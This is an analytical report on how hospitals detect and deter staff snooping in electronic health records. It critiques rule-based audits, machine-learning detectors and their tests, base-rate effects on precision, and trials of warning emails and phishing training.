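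Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, later added the patient's diagnosis as a possible link. A cancer nurse may have a reason to open a leukemia patient's record even if no appointment or order connects the two. The purpose was again to leave the compliance officer fewer accesses to review by hand. But a diagnosis is a looser link than an appointment, since it would also explain why a cancer nurse looked up an acquaintance who had just been diagnosed with cancer.

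### The rules that hospitals use

Many hospitals start with a list of suspicious patterns and flag the accesses that match. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software, used at a North Carolina hospital system, that combines personnel data with the access log and flags staff who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbors and VIPs. The privacy office then has to follow up on each alert.

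The NHS list of warning signs is longer, and most of them have an obvious innocent cause:

| Flag | A proper access that would set it off |
|---|---|
| Several records with the same surname | A nurse vaccinates three siblings |
| A colleague | The colleague comes in with a broken wrist |
| A neighbor | A community nurse covers the district where she lives |
| A person well known locally or nationally | The mayor has a surgeon too |
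| A record inactive for over a year | A healthy patient returns after five years |
| A child's record, opened by someone with no child-specific role | A hospital pharmacist checks a child's dose |
| One record opened unusually often | The patient spends a month in intensive care |

Hospital policies allow for such cases. The access policy of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (VUMC 2023, last revised in July 2026) bars staff from the records of co-workers, friends and relatives unless the patient has authorized it in writing or the employee is directly involved in the patient's care. When an employee is flagged for opening a co-worker's record, reviewers therefore have to check both exceptions before they can call it a breach.

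The same is true of flags based on time. The NHS mentions access outside working hours as a pattern that spot checks might pick up. But a doctor may write a note 24 hours after seeing the patient, as Fabbri pointed out in *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* (Healthcare IT News). He wanted the industry to look at the context of accesses instead of counting them, an approach his company sells.

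The NHS suggests that people who work closely with a team are often best placed to notice unusual activity. They would know, for example, who covers which district and who stays late to write notes. But at UCLA, James Tenney's own supervisor had been reading his records, so a hospital shouldn't rely entirely on line managers to catch snooping.

### How well the rules pick out suspicious accesses

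Hospitals adopted these rules because they sound sensible. Hedda reviewed the field in a 2018 Vanderbilt master's thesis, *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, and found that rule-based auditing was common but nobody had evaluated it empirically.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) tested individual rules on one week of data from a large record system, about 8 million accesses. They found that some high-risk flags came up more often than theory predicted. Using only five simple clinical reasons, they could explain between 16 and 43 percent of the high-risk accesses.

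If a rule raises 1,000 alerts, a program could clear at least 160 to 430 of them before staff follow up on any. A hospital that already has flagging software could do this by adding the explanation step. The range is a minimum because it relies on only five reasons. At Michigan, 25 rules that used working groups explained 73 percent of first accesses.

If the explained accesses were all proper, these figures cap the rules' precision (the share of alerts that are improper accesses) at 57 to 84 percent. That cap is of little use to a privacy officer, because the data would look the same whether the true figure was 50 percent or 1 percent. The study also doesn't give the share of all snooping that the rules would catch. An employee who reads the chart of a stranger with an interesting injury matches none of the patterns in the table.

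The surplus of flags could come from snooping or from ordinary care. Curious staff would open their neighbors' and colleagues' records more often than theory predicts, but hospital staff also tend to live near the hospital and get treated there, so a busy nurse will meet neighbors and colleagues as patients. Telling these causes apart would require investigating a sample of the flagged accesses one by one.

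Fabbri's company would benefit if hospitals came to distrust plain rules, so the result calls for some caution. Still, the claim that many flagged accesses have ordinary reasons is modest, and Nottingham's trust had rejected FairWarning for producing too many results.

### Proper accesses without a link, and snooping with one

The Michigan study and the study of the rules could both count how many accesses had a link in the database, but not how many were snooping, because nobody had interviewed the employees. More studies of this kind would help only with the count of linked accesses, and few exist. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, a 2026 paper on machine-learning detectors, still describes testing on real audit logs as rare.

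Some of the people Nottingham's investigators interviewed had been looking for patients to take part in research. A program that searched appointments and orders might have found no link between these people and the patients, since a researcher who opens a record and decides that the patient is unsuitable may leave no other trace. Even with a very complete database, some honest people would still have to explain why they opened a record.

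Snooping by people with a link to the patient is a more serious problem, since a program that sets explained accesses aside would leave it unreviewed. ECRI's *EHR Audits Notify Practices about Improper Access; Avoiding EHR Implementation Pitfalls* (2012) describes a registrar who checked patients in at an emergency department. He opened the records of people who had come in after car crashes and allegedly sold their information. A rule that linked him to the department's patients would have explained many of these accesses. To notice him, a reviewer would have had to look at all his accesses together and ask why so many of the patients had been in crashes.

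According to a case study from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the buyer's employees contacted the patients to offer chiropractic and legal services, and the scheme ran from late 2009 to mid-2011. The hospital fired the registrar in July 2011 for opening the record of a physician who had been shot dead in one of its parking garages. It did not check what other records he had opened, so it did not find out about the crash victims.

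## How well detection software performs in tests

A program that compares thousands of employees could in principle detect a pattern like the registrar's interest in crash victims. Researchers have built such programs since at least 2011, and most have reported good scores. A score is meaningful only if the testers knew which accesses in the log were snooping, and hospitals rarely know that. Some research teams asked privacy officers to judge a sample of accesses. Others added fake accesses to a real log or invented the whole log, which makes the test easier to pass.

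### Training a program on privacy officers' judgments

*Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access* (Boxwala, Kim and colleagues, 2011) described each access by 26 features that might bear on whether it was proper, such as the employee's job, whether the patient had recently visited a clinic, and whether employee and patient shared a last name. Privacy officers at a Boston hospital group labeled 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers trained two standard kinds of program on those labels. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to an access, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates the suspicious accesses from the rest.

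A hospital that relies on simple rules flags every case where an employee opens the record of a patient with the same last name. A trained program can learn to treat the shared name as less suspicious if the patient had an appointment that week, because the appointment lowers the total score.

Researchers usually score such programs by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen improper access above a randomly chosen proper one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. On the 1,291 accesses, logistic regression scored 0.91 and the support vector machine 0.95.

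The researchers also tested the programs on 58 accesses that the hospitals had separately investigated and found to be improper. Logistic regression caught 76 percent of them and the support vector machine 79 percent, while a simpler baseline method caught none. Confirmed cases are the best evidence for testing these programs, and 58 is a lot for this field. But because all 58 were improper, this test could not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every access would have caught them all.

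### Borrowing from film recommendations

A program trained this way uses the features of the employee and the patient but not their identities. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, thought this wasted information, because a patient whose record has attracted one snooper may well attract another, and an employee who has snooped once may do it again.

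Collaborative filtering is the technique that websites use to recommend films. The website has a table of users and films, mostly empty, and predicts the missing ratings from the ones it has. In the hospital version the patients take the place of the films, and the "rating" is how suspicious it would be for this employee to open this patient's record. The score for an access *a*, by user *u* to the record of patient *p*, is

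score(*a*) = *f*(*w*·*φ*(*a*) + *α*ᵤ·*β*ₚ + *γ*ᵤ + *δ*ₚ + *μ*)

- *w*·*φ*(*a*) is the weighted sum of features, as in logistic regression.
- *α*ᵤ·*β*ₚ measures how badly this user and this patient go together. The program works out a short list of numbers for each of them from past cases, and multiplies the lists.
- *γ*ᵤ and *δ*ₚ are the general tendencies of this user to snoop and of this patient to attract snoopers.
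- *μ* is a constant, and *f* turns the total into a score.

Most employees and patients have no past cases for the program to learn from, so it sorts them into groups. A new cardiologist, for example, starts with the general profile for cardiologists.

Menon and colleagues tested detection programs on 34.1 million accesses at two Boston hospitals over six months of 2009. Security experts had labeled 1,504 of these accesses, about one in eight of them as violations. Logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.969, and the full version of collaborative filtering scored 0.992. When the researchers set each program to raise no false alarms, collaborative filtering caught nearly twice as many violations as logistic regression.

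A flaw in the labels weakened the test. For each user in the sample, either every labeled access was a violation or none was, because the officers had found it natural to pick out suspicious people and then randomly sample what those people had opened. A program that knew the users' identities could have scored perfectly by memorizing which users had violations. The researchers therefore had to remove the identities of users and patients and keep only their groups, so they could not test their main idea, that knowing the individual helps.

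The flaw may also have raised every program's score. The sample covered 313 users, with about five labeled accesses each. If the researchers split the accesses at random into training and test sets, most users would have appeared in both. A program might then have recognized a user from their combination of job and group, even without a name. A hospital needs a program that can catch someone it has never suspected, but the test may have measured the easier task of recognizing users from the training data.

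The method also did well on public data from Amazon, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. That data records whether the company allowed or refused an employee access to a file, so this tests how well the method predicts permissions, which has little to do with detecting snooping by people who already have them.

### What the officers made of it

Labels are scarce because they take a lot of work to produce. To label one access, an officer might make several phone calls, send emails, interview the employee's supervisor and look through several record systems. Menon and colleagues report that officers could rarely get through more than a few hundred cases in a review period. The researchers also tried using the unlabeled accesses, which hardly helped in early experiments.

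Toward the end of the 2011 study, the Boston hospitals investigated accesses that the earlier programs had scored as suspicious. One person faced dismissal as a result, and others received warnings and retraining. The hospitals also ran a campaign to explain the rules, because some employees did not know they were forbidden to open a family member's record.

The officers were more interested in a colored chart showing which groups of staff and patients produced the highest scores than in collaborative filtering's better test results. Moving from manual auditing to any software had already given them most of what they wanted. On the chart, the records of patients dead for more than a year stood out, for example, especially when the user opened more than 200 records a day. An officer can check a pattern like this and use it to decide where to look next, while a score of 0.97 for a single access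 gives the officer nothing to ask the employee about.

### Looking for people who don't fit in

A program that looks for staff who behave unlike their colleagues doesn't need labels. You Chen, Steve Nyemba and Bradley Malin at Vanderbilt University developed one called CADS (community anomaly detection system). Like the Michigan program, CADS groups staff into communities by the records they have in common. It then measures how far each employee is from the nearest community. Someone who opens records all over the hospital for private reasons will be far from every community, unlike a cardiology nurse, who will be close to other cardiology staff.

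Chen, Nyemba and Malin (2012), in *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems*, compared CADS with MetaCADS, a version that also takes account of what the records are about, such as the patients' diagnoses. MetaCADS worked best when there were few snoopers. When there were many, CADS was the safer choice, probably because MetaCADS starts to treat snoopers as a community if enough of them open the records of patients with the same common conditions.

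CADS judges people by their overall pattern of access, so it is well suited to catching someone like Lawanda Jackson at UCLA, who opened the records of 939 patients. It might have flagged her supervisor instead, though, because she was using the supervisor's password. It is much less suited to catching a nurse who opens one neighbor's record among thousands of proper accesses, because that one access hardly changes her pattern.

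The Vanderbilt researchers therefore built a second detector, which judges single accesses. For each patient, it takes everyone who opened the record and measures how similar each pair is by comparing the other records they open. It then removes one person at a time. If the average similarity of the rest goes up, it flags that person's access as suspicious.

Suppose three ward nurses and one stranger opened a record. Each pair of nurses has a similarity of 0.6, and the stranger has a similarity of 0 with everyone. The average over the six pairs is 0.3. Without the stranger, it rises to 0.6, so the stranger's access gets a score of +0.3. Without one nurse, it falls to 0.2, so each nurse's access gets a score of −0.1.

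The researchers tested this on 30 weeks of Vanderbilt's log from 2006, with about 1.3 million accesses by 6,015 users. The log did not show which accesses, if any, were snooping, so they picked users at random, added accesses to random patients' records under those users' names, and checked whether the detector ranked the added accesses above the real ones.

The result depended on how many fake accesses each user had. The AUC was about 0.9 with 30 fake accesses but about 0.65 with one, meaning that the detector ranked the fake access above a real one only about two times in three. The lower score is the relevant one for the many snoopers who look up one person they know. Even that score may overstate how well the detector would catch them, because the fake accesses were random pairs of users and patients, as in the Michigan test.

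The detector also performed poorly on records that many people had opened. Large groups of hospital staff have little in common, so removing one person barely changes the group's average similarity. The method is therefore poorly suited to a famous patient's record, which may attract dozens of snoopers.

The researchers treated every real access as proper when they calculated these scores. If some of those accesses were snooping and the detector ranked them high, the test counted them as errors, which would make the detector look slightly worse than it is.

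### Logs that researchers made up

Hospitals seldom release their logs, so some researchers write programs to generate artificial ones. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* tests a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that compresses each log entry into a few dozen numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Because it is trained on mostly ordinary entries, it rebuilds strange ones badly. Entries with larger rebuilding errors are treated as more suspicious.

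The test data began as 2,000 invented log entries by 50 fictitious users. To make anomalies, the researchers gave some entries an unusual department or an unusually high number of records. They then enlarged the data to 10,500 entries, mostly by adding slightly altered copies, for example with the time shifted by up to ten minutes.

In a test on 2,000 entries, 113 of them anomalies, the detector caught 106 anomalies and raised nine false alarms. Its precision (the share of flagged entries that were anomalies) was 0.92, and its recall (the share of anomalies it caught) was 0.94. It wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the ordinary entries.

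These figures are excellent, but the researchers designed the problem themselves. In the sample entries they print, the ordinary ones involve one to four records and the anomalous one involves eight. A rule that flagged large numbers of records would find many of the anomalies, but most snoopers don't open large numbers of records at once. A clerk who opens one colleague's chart in the clerk's own department during working hours would look ordinary in this data.

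The test has two further problems. Because of the altered copies, a test entry may have had a near-duplicate in the training data. The researchers also say they set aside 15 percent of their data for testing, which would be 1,575 of the 10,500 entries, but they report results on 2,000. Some of the test entries may have been in the training data too.

The choice of threshold is a more serious problem for hospitals. The detector flags an entry if its error is larger than 95 percent of the errors in training. That works when about one entry in twenty is an anomaly, as in the invented log. But a hospital that trained the detector on its own log and kept the same threshold would flag about one access in twenty whether or not anybody was snooping. It could raise the threshold, but the recall of 0.94 would then no longer apply.

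*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes a more elaborate simulation of a year in a hospital with 53 employees, with shifts, wards and an emergency department. The log contains 281,886 entries, including 1,145 that were malicious and 7,647 that were unusual but legitimate, such as a doctor from another department helping in an emergency. Including the legitimate but unusual entries makes the test fairer, because such accesses cause many of the false alarms in real hospitals.

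The malicious entries, however, simulated attackers who had stolen an employee's password, not snooping employees. These attackers opened more records than a real employee would and often ignored the usual order of work. An insider has no need to behave like an outsider in a hurry.

Nine standard programs then judged each employee's activity one day at a time. In the best arrangement, several reached a precision of 0.998 in finding the malicious days, with a recall between 0.83 and 0.86. The precision figure is probably an average of some kind, because the test period contained only 101 malicious days. A single false alarm would have lowered precision to 0.99 or less, and with no false alarms it would have been 1.

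The same programs did much worse at telling ordinary days from unusual ones. The best precision was about 0.66, so about a third of the days flagged as unusual were ordinary. The researchers concluded that malicious days were easier to recognize than legitimate but unusual ones, which is true in this simulation because they had made the attackers conspicuous. They also warned that real data can be noisier, which would probably lower the scores.

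### Comparing the tests

| Test | Log | How the testers knew what was improper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxwala and colleagues, first test | Real | Privacy officers judged 1,291 accesses | AUC 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Boxwala and colleagues, second test | Real | Hospitals had investigated 58 accesses and found them improper | Caught 76 to 79% |
| Menon and colleagues | Real | Security experts judged 1,504 accesses | AUC 0.97 to 0.99 |
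| Vanderbilt's detector for single accesses | Real, with fakes added | Researchers added the fakes | AUC 0.65 for one fake access, about 0.9 for 30 |
| *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* | Invented | Researchers simulated password thieves | Recall up to 0.88, precision close to 1 |
| *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* | Invented | Researchers made anomalies by rule | Recall 0.94, precision 0.92 |

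The last column isn't a fair ranking of the programs, because they were tested on different kinds of data. The 2011 programs missed about a fifth of the confirmed cases, but those cases were real, so a hospital should trust that result more than the 2026 detector's 0.94, which came from an invented log. A test on an invented log can show that a program runs and finds the patterns it was built to find, but not that snoopers produce those patterns, because the researchers chose the patterns when they wrote the log.

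Testing a program on a real log doesn't show how well it works either, if nobody knows which accesses in the log were improper. At a specialist hospital in Liverpool, a program that looks for outliers picked 145 unusual entries from a log of about a million. An analyst could check 145 entries in a few days, but without labels nobody can tell how many snoopers the program missed. The 2021 review that accompanied the simulation found that 15 of 18 earlier studies had used real data, but only eight reported what they had treated as the correct answer.

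### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Improper accesses were far more common in all of the labeled or invented data than they are likely to be in a hospital's log. One in eight of the Boston labels was a violation, and about one in eighteen of the 2026 detector's test entries was an anomaly. Precision depends heavily on this share, called the base rate.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that staff open records 10 million times a month and that one access in 10,000 is improper. A detector catches 95 percent of improper accesses and wrongly flags 1 percent of proper ones.

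- There are 1,000 improper accesses, and the detector catches 950.
- There are 9,999,000 proper accesses, and the detector flags 99,990 of them.
- The privacy office receives 100,940 alerts, of which 950, or 0.94 percent, are snooping.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking every alert would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. Most hospitals can't spare that many, and a reviewer who has just cleared ninety innocent colleagues in a row may not check the next one carefully.

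The general formula, with *r* for the share of improper accesses that the detector catches, *q* for the share of proper accesses that it wrongly flags, and *b* for the base rate, is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *q*(1 − *b*))

The same detector has a very different precision at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 2 in 5 | 98% |
| 1 in 8 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
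| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The first row is close to what the Nottingham trust and Haga Hospital found when they checked who had opened the records of notorious or famous patients. Almost any detector would look good in that case, but a hospital that already knows which patient to check has little need for one. The second row matches the Boston labels.

The detector in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* has a lower false-alarm rate than the one in the example. At a base rate of one in 10,000, its error rates would still give a precision of about 2 percent, compared with 92 percent in the test. Its developers acknowledge that anomalies usually make up less than 1 percent of entries in real systems.

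Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching a few more snoopers. If the detector in the example caught every improper access, its precision would rise only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. For half of its alerts to be snooping, it could wrongly flag at most about one proper access in 10,500. None of these tests had enough reliably labeled proper accesses to measure a rate that low; the Boston sample had roughly 1,300.

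The base rate is unknown, so the real figure could be much better or worse than 0.9 percent. The example also counts each access separately, though an officer investigates people. If one snooper accounts for twenty of the alerts, grouping alerts by employee shortens the queue and makes that person easier to spot.

### Filtering first

A hospital can raise the base rate of improper accesses before the detector runs by removing the accesses that a program like Michigan's can explain. Suppose this filter removes 95 percent of proper accesses, and also 10 percent of improper ones because some snoopers have a work connection to the patient.

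| | Detector alone | Filter, then detector |
|---|---|---|
| Proper accesses that the detector sees | 9,999,000 | 499,950 |
| Improper accesses that the detector sees | 1,000 | 900 |
| False alarms | 99,990 | about 5,000 |
| Snooping caught | 950 | 855 |
| Total alerts | 100,940 | about 5,855 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |

With the filter, the hospital misses 95 more improper accesses but has 95,000 fewer alerts to check. If each alert takes ten minutes, six people could check the rest. If the hospital can check only 5,000 alerts a month and picks them at random, it will catch about 730 improper accesses with the filter and about 47 without it.

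This calculation assumes that the filter and the detector make their mistakes independently, which is probably untrue. Many of the proper accesses that the filter leaves come from staff who cover the whole hospital, and a detector that looks for unusual behavior is likely to flag them more often. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the remaining proper accesses instead of 1 percent, there would be about 25,000 false alarms and precision would fall to 3 percent. In the worst case, all 99,990 original false alarms would remain, and the filter would not have helped the hospital.

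The loss of 10 percent is a guess too, and a filter that accepts loose explanations would lose more.

Software vendors advertise how many accesses their filters remove. Maize Analytics did this in its Internet2 summary, where it also claimed to rank accesses by how suspicious they are. The summary doesn't say how much snooping the filter removes along with the proper accesses, which a hospital would also need to know. A buyer could ask the company to run the software on the hospital's old logs, then check how it ranked the cases the hospital has already confirmed as snooping.

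Another way to reduce the number of accesses to review is to examine only those for which staff had to break the glass. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* describes a program that sorted more than 60,000 such accesses at a large university medical center into plausible and questionable ones, without needing labels or much other data. Hospital staff and outside experts checked the results by hand. The data protection officer could then concentrate on the questionable accesses instead of drawing random samples. This use of software is modest and believable, but it covers only snoopers who met the prompt, and an expert reading the log can judge whether an access looks questionable but can't be certain that it was improper.

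### The snoopers who never get caught

Even the confirmed cases in Boston include only snooping that somebody found. Programs trained on such cases learn the patterns of snoopers who were caught, and testers usually evaluate them on the same kind of cases.

The way hospitals find cases makes them more likely to catch some snoopers than others. According to CMS's *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, the hospital where the registrar had worked learned more about the crash scheme because a woman complained about a phone call. The caller had asked for her daughter, recited the details of an accident and offered a lawyer. The hospital checked who had opened the patient's record, and a wider search of the log found thousands of records opened from one terminal. If the scheme's buyers had been more discreet on the phone, those accesses might have remained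 in the log as examples of proper use.

Menon and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own data. Officers mostly labeled obviously improper accesses, which may not resemble the ones a program is later used to check.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 improper accesses are of the conspicuous kind that officers find, such as a clerk opening a celebrity's record. The other 700 are careful, such as a nurse reading about an acquaintance on her own ward. A detector trained on the conspicuous kind catches 95 percent of those and 20 percent of the careful ones, which is 425 in all, or 43 percent. A test on cases that officers had already found would still show a 95 percent detection rate, however many cases it included.

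Some of the labels for proper accesses are probably wrong as well. An officer who finds that the nurse was on shift and the patient was on her ward will mark the access as appropriate, even if she was snooping. The program is then trained to treat similar accesses as proper.

A labeled random sample would include careful and careless snoopers in their true proportions, but at a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,504 accesses would most likely contain no snooping. To collect as many violations as the Boston experts did, officers would have to investigate nearly 1.9 million randomly chosen accesses, with phone calls and interviews for the doubtful ones. The experts chose suspicious people because it was the only practical way to get examples.

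A hospital could learn more about what its detector misses by having officers investigate a few hundred accesses each year that the detector scored as harmless. These could be chosen at random from the kinds of access where snooping is most plausible, such as colleagues' records or patients on the employee's own ward. Finding even three or four improper ones would show that the detector was missing many more. But officers would have to spend hours questioning staff whom the log gave no reason to suspect, and they already have more alerts than they can check.

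## The controlled trial of warning emails, and other tests of deterrence

A hospital can send a snooping employee a warning, which costs very little, instead of firing them. In 2018 an American hospital emailed warnings to about half of the snoopers its software found and said nothing to the rest for up to seven months. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reported that the emails cut repeat offenses by 95 percent. This seems to be the only controlled trial of any measure against snooping.

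### Four repeat offenders against ninety

Between January 1 and July 31, 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical center flagged 444 employees, all professional medical staff. Each had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. It punished nobody during the trial, so that punishments would not affect the results, and afterwards disciplined all the offenders under its usual policy.

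The article describes a fairly mild email telling employees that they had opened a record without a known work reason and that doing so violates privacy. The sample email in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, is much more alarming. It names the patient and the date, says the privacy office is investigating a potential breach, and demands answers to a list of questions within five days. The trial therefore tested something closer to the start of an investigation than to a reminder.

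| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who offended again by July 31 | 4 | 90 |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

Of the 219 staff who were emailed, 4 (1.8 percent) offended again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40 percent) who were not emailed. The emailed staff were 95 percent less likely to offend again. That figure is uncertain because only four of them reoffended, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 88 to 98 percent. Every five emails meant about two fewer repeat offenders.

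### Could something else explain the gap?

The article's title calls the trial nonrandomized, and the article follows a reporting guideline for nonrandomized studies. But its methods section says the emailed employees were randomly selected, and the registry entry calls the trial randomized. Neither explains how the employees were selected. The article also doesn't compare the two groups by job or by whose records they had opened, so readers can't tell whether the groups were alike in those respects.

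Poor selection could have exaggerated the effect, but it probably didn't create it. If the recipients had been picked at random and the emails had done nothing, about 46 of the 94 repeat offenders would have been in the emailed group, instead of four. For selection alone to explain that gap, whoever picked the recipients would have needed to guess almost perfectly who was going to offend again.

The way the hospital confirmed the breaches is a more serious concern. According to Jiang and colleagues, all the accesses later proved to be breaches, with neither a work reason nor the patient's permission. Either the software raised no false alarms, which would be remarkable, or somebody removed them from the count. Staff who were emailed could explain themselves within days, but the others may not have had the chance until the trial ended, when some would have forgotten why they opened the record.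 An employee with a real but unrecorded reason to be in a patient's chart would open it repeatedly, as most repeat offenders in the unwarned group did. The hospital's checks may have caught all such cases, but the article doesn't describe those checks.

The trial also has a conflict of interest. Nick Culbertson, one of its three authors, was the chief executive of Protenus, which sponsored the trial and sells monitoring software to hospitals. A hospital that believes the 95 percent figure has a good reason to buy such software. The other two authors, at Michigan State and Johns Hopkins, couldn't check the cases themselves because the names of staff and patients had been removed from the records they analyzed.

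Another copy of the registry entry, Decentrialz's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, gives February 2022 as the date of its last update. The researchers had finished their analysis by then, so the entry isn't proof that they chose their measure in advance. It specifies a follow-up of 12 weeks from each employee's first offense, but the researchers counted repeats until the end of July. This makes little difference to the result, because without the 56 repeat accesses that came after 90 days, the unwarned group would still have 270, against four in the warned group.

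The article's methods section also includes a sentence about comparing the Medicaid costs of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which evidently belongs to another paper. The error doesn't affect the counts, but it suggests that nobody proofread the article carefully.

The hospital used the same monitoring system to detect first and repeat offenses, so an employee who switched to a colleague's account after the warning, or asked a friend to look, would have counted as a success. Few people would go to that trouble to see a cousin's test results. Others may have asked the patient for written permission, which the hospital accepted, and that would be a real improvement.

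So the emails very probably worked on these employees, though the true effect may be smaller than 95 percent. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial at another hospital. A repeat would be awkward to justify, because the hospital would again have to watch people reopen patients' records without intervening. A hospital could avoid that problem by warning everyone and comparing, say, emails sent the same night with emails sent a week later.

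### Going back to the same record

In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat accesses were to the same patient's record as before, so these employees were mostly following one person's case. The patients were probably often relatives, colleagues or friends, whose records hospital policy barred employees from opening without written permission. *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022), Protenus' press release about the trial, gives access to a family member's information as an example of the common, low-risk kind of violation.

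Some of these employees may not have known they were breaking a rule, like the staff in Boston who thought they could look up their own families. The email both told them the rule and frightened them. Protenus attributes the result to education in its press release, but the trial can't separate the two effects, so a hospital would be guessing if it assumed that a friendly reminder would work equally well.

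Culbertson also argued in the press release that small violations can escalate into riskier ones if a hospital ignores them. The trial gives this little support. In up to seven months, the unwarned group made only 13 repeat accesses to other patients' records. The emailed group made none, but if two or three people made all 13, chance could easily explain the difference. The trial therefore provides strong evidence about stopping an employee from returning to one record, but very little about stopping someone who reads many strangers' charts.

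### Forty percent of those who heard nothing

The monitoring system detected every offense counted for the unwarned group. But those employees saw no consequences after opening a forbidden record, and 40 percent of them did it again, averaging 3.6 further accesses each.

The 40 percent figure is an underestimate in one respect, because an employee flagged in late July had only a few days to offend again. The other 60 percent did not necessarily respect the rules, since many people look up a patient once and learn what they wanted to know.

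Logging may still deter some staff. The trial could not measure this, because its 444 participants did not include staff who never snooped because they knew about the log, and it had no comparison hospital without a log. It does suggest that logging is a much weaker deterrent for people who have already snooped and heard nothing. Notices like Nottingham's, which told staff at login that the trust could audit everything they did, may deter a new employee but stop working once that employee has looked up a neighbor without consequence.

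The timing of the warning also matters. In the unwarned group, 27 percent of repeat accesses came within ten days of the first offense and 83 percent within 90 days. An email sent ten days after the access would have been too late to prevent about a quarter of the repeats, and a review of the log every three months would have been too late to prevent most of them. Sending the email the same night requires software that reads the log continuously. At this hospital the software found about two new offenders a day, which one privacy officer could probably handle.

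### People the hospital has not caught

The hospital had already caught everyone in the trial once, so the trial measured specific deterrence, the effect of a warning on the person who receives it, but not general deterrence, the effect on everyone else. Emailed staff may have told their colleagues and deterred some of them too, but the researchers had no way to count people who decided not to look at a record as a result.

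The difference limits how much the emails can achieve. Suppose that 1,000 employees snoop at a hospital. According to the trial's averages, each makes 2.45 improper accesses if nobody intervenes and 1.02 if the hospital emails them after the first. If the undetected snoopers behave like the unwarned group, the total depends on how many the hospital catches the first time:

| Share of snoopers caught at the first access | Improper accesses | Reduction |
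|---|---|---|
| None | 2,450 | |
| 10% | 2,307 | 6% |
| 50% | 1,735 | 29% |
| 100% | 1,020 | 58% |

Even a hospital that caught every snooper would still have 1,000 first accesses, and one that caught a tenth of its snoopers would see little difference. To do better, a hospital would need to deter people before they look.

The trial is also a poor guide to people who mean to sell information or harm someone, like the worker who tried to sell the Princess of Wales's records, described in Muncaster's *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident* (2026). Someone with a buyer may need to look only once, so an email that night would come too late. If one snooper in 200 were selling records, the emailed group would have included about one such person, and the trial's result would be about 95 percent whether or not the email stopped them. The trial also left out administrative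 staff. One such employee, UCLA's Lawanda Jackson, kept snooping after written counseling.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego

Researchers have run much larger experiments on a related problem, phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into clicking a link or typing in a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months of 2023 to test two kinds of training.

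All staff had to take an online security course once a year. Like the yearly confidentiality training that many hospitals require, it went to everyone and gave no feedback on individual behavior. Employees who had taken the course in the past month clicked on the fake emails about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The hospital did not randomize the dates, and the comparison would miss any benefit that never faded. But the course probably did little, since no effect was visible even in the first month.

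The second kind of training did give individual feedback. The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw a page saying they had fallen for a test and explaining how to spot the next one. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. The click rate among trained staff was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more: about 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake password notice, and 31 percent on a fake change to the vacation policy. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

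The phishing trial and the warning-email trial measured different things, so the 1.7-point difference in the first and the drop from 40 to 2 percent in the second don't show that warnings work and training doesn't. A snooper can decide not to look at a record, but someone who falls for a phishing email has been fooled and can't simply decide not to be fooled next time. UC San Diego Health also promised its staff that the phishing results would not affect their employment, whereas the warning email announced an investigation. And the phishing trial kept sending new lures, while most repeat snoopers went back to the same record. The phishing equivalent of the warning-email trial would be to tell people that an email was fake and then see whether they clicked on the same email again.

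UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend relying more on technical protections, such as two-factor authentication, which would not stop a snooper.

### Warnings copied to the manager

An experiment at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees tested a warning more like the hospital's emails. In 2021, Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 of its staff (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024). In one group, anyone who entered a password on the fake website got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no follow-up email.

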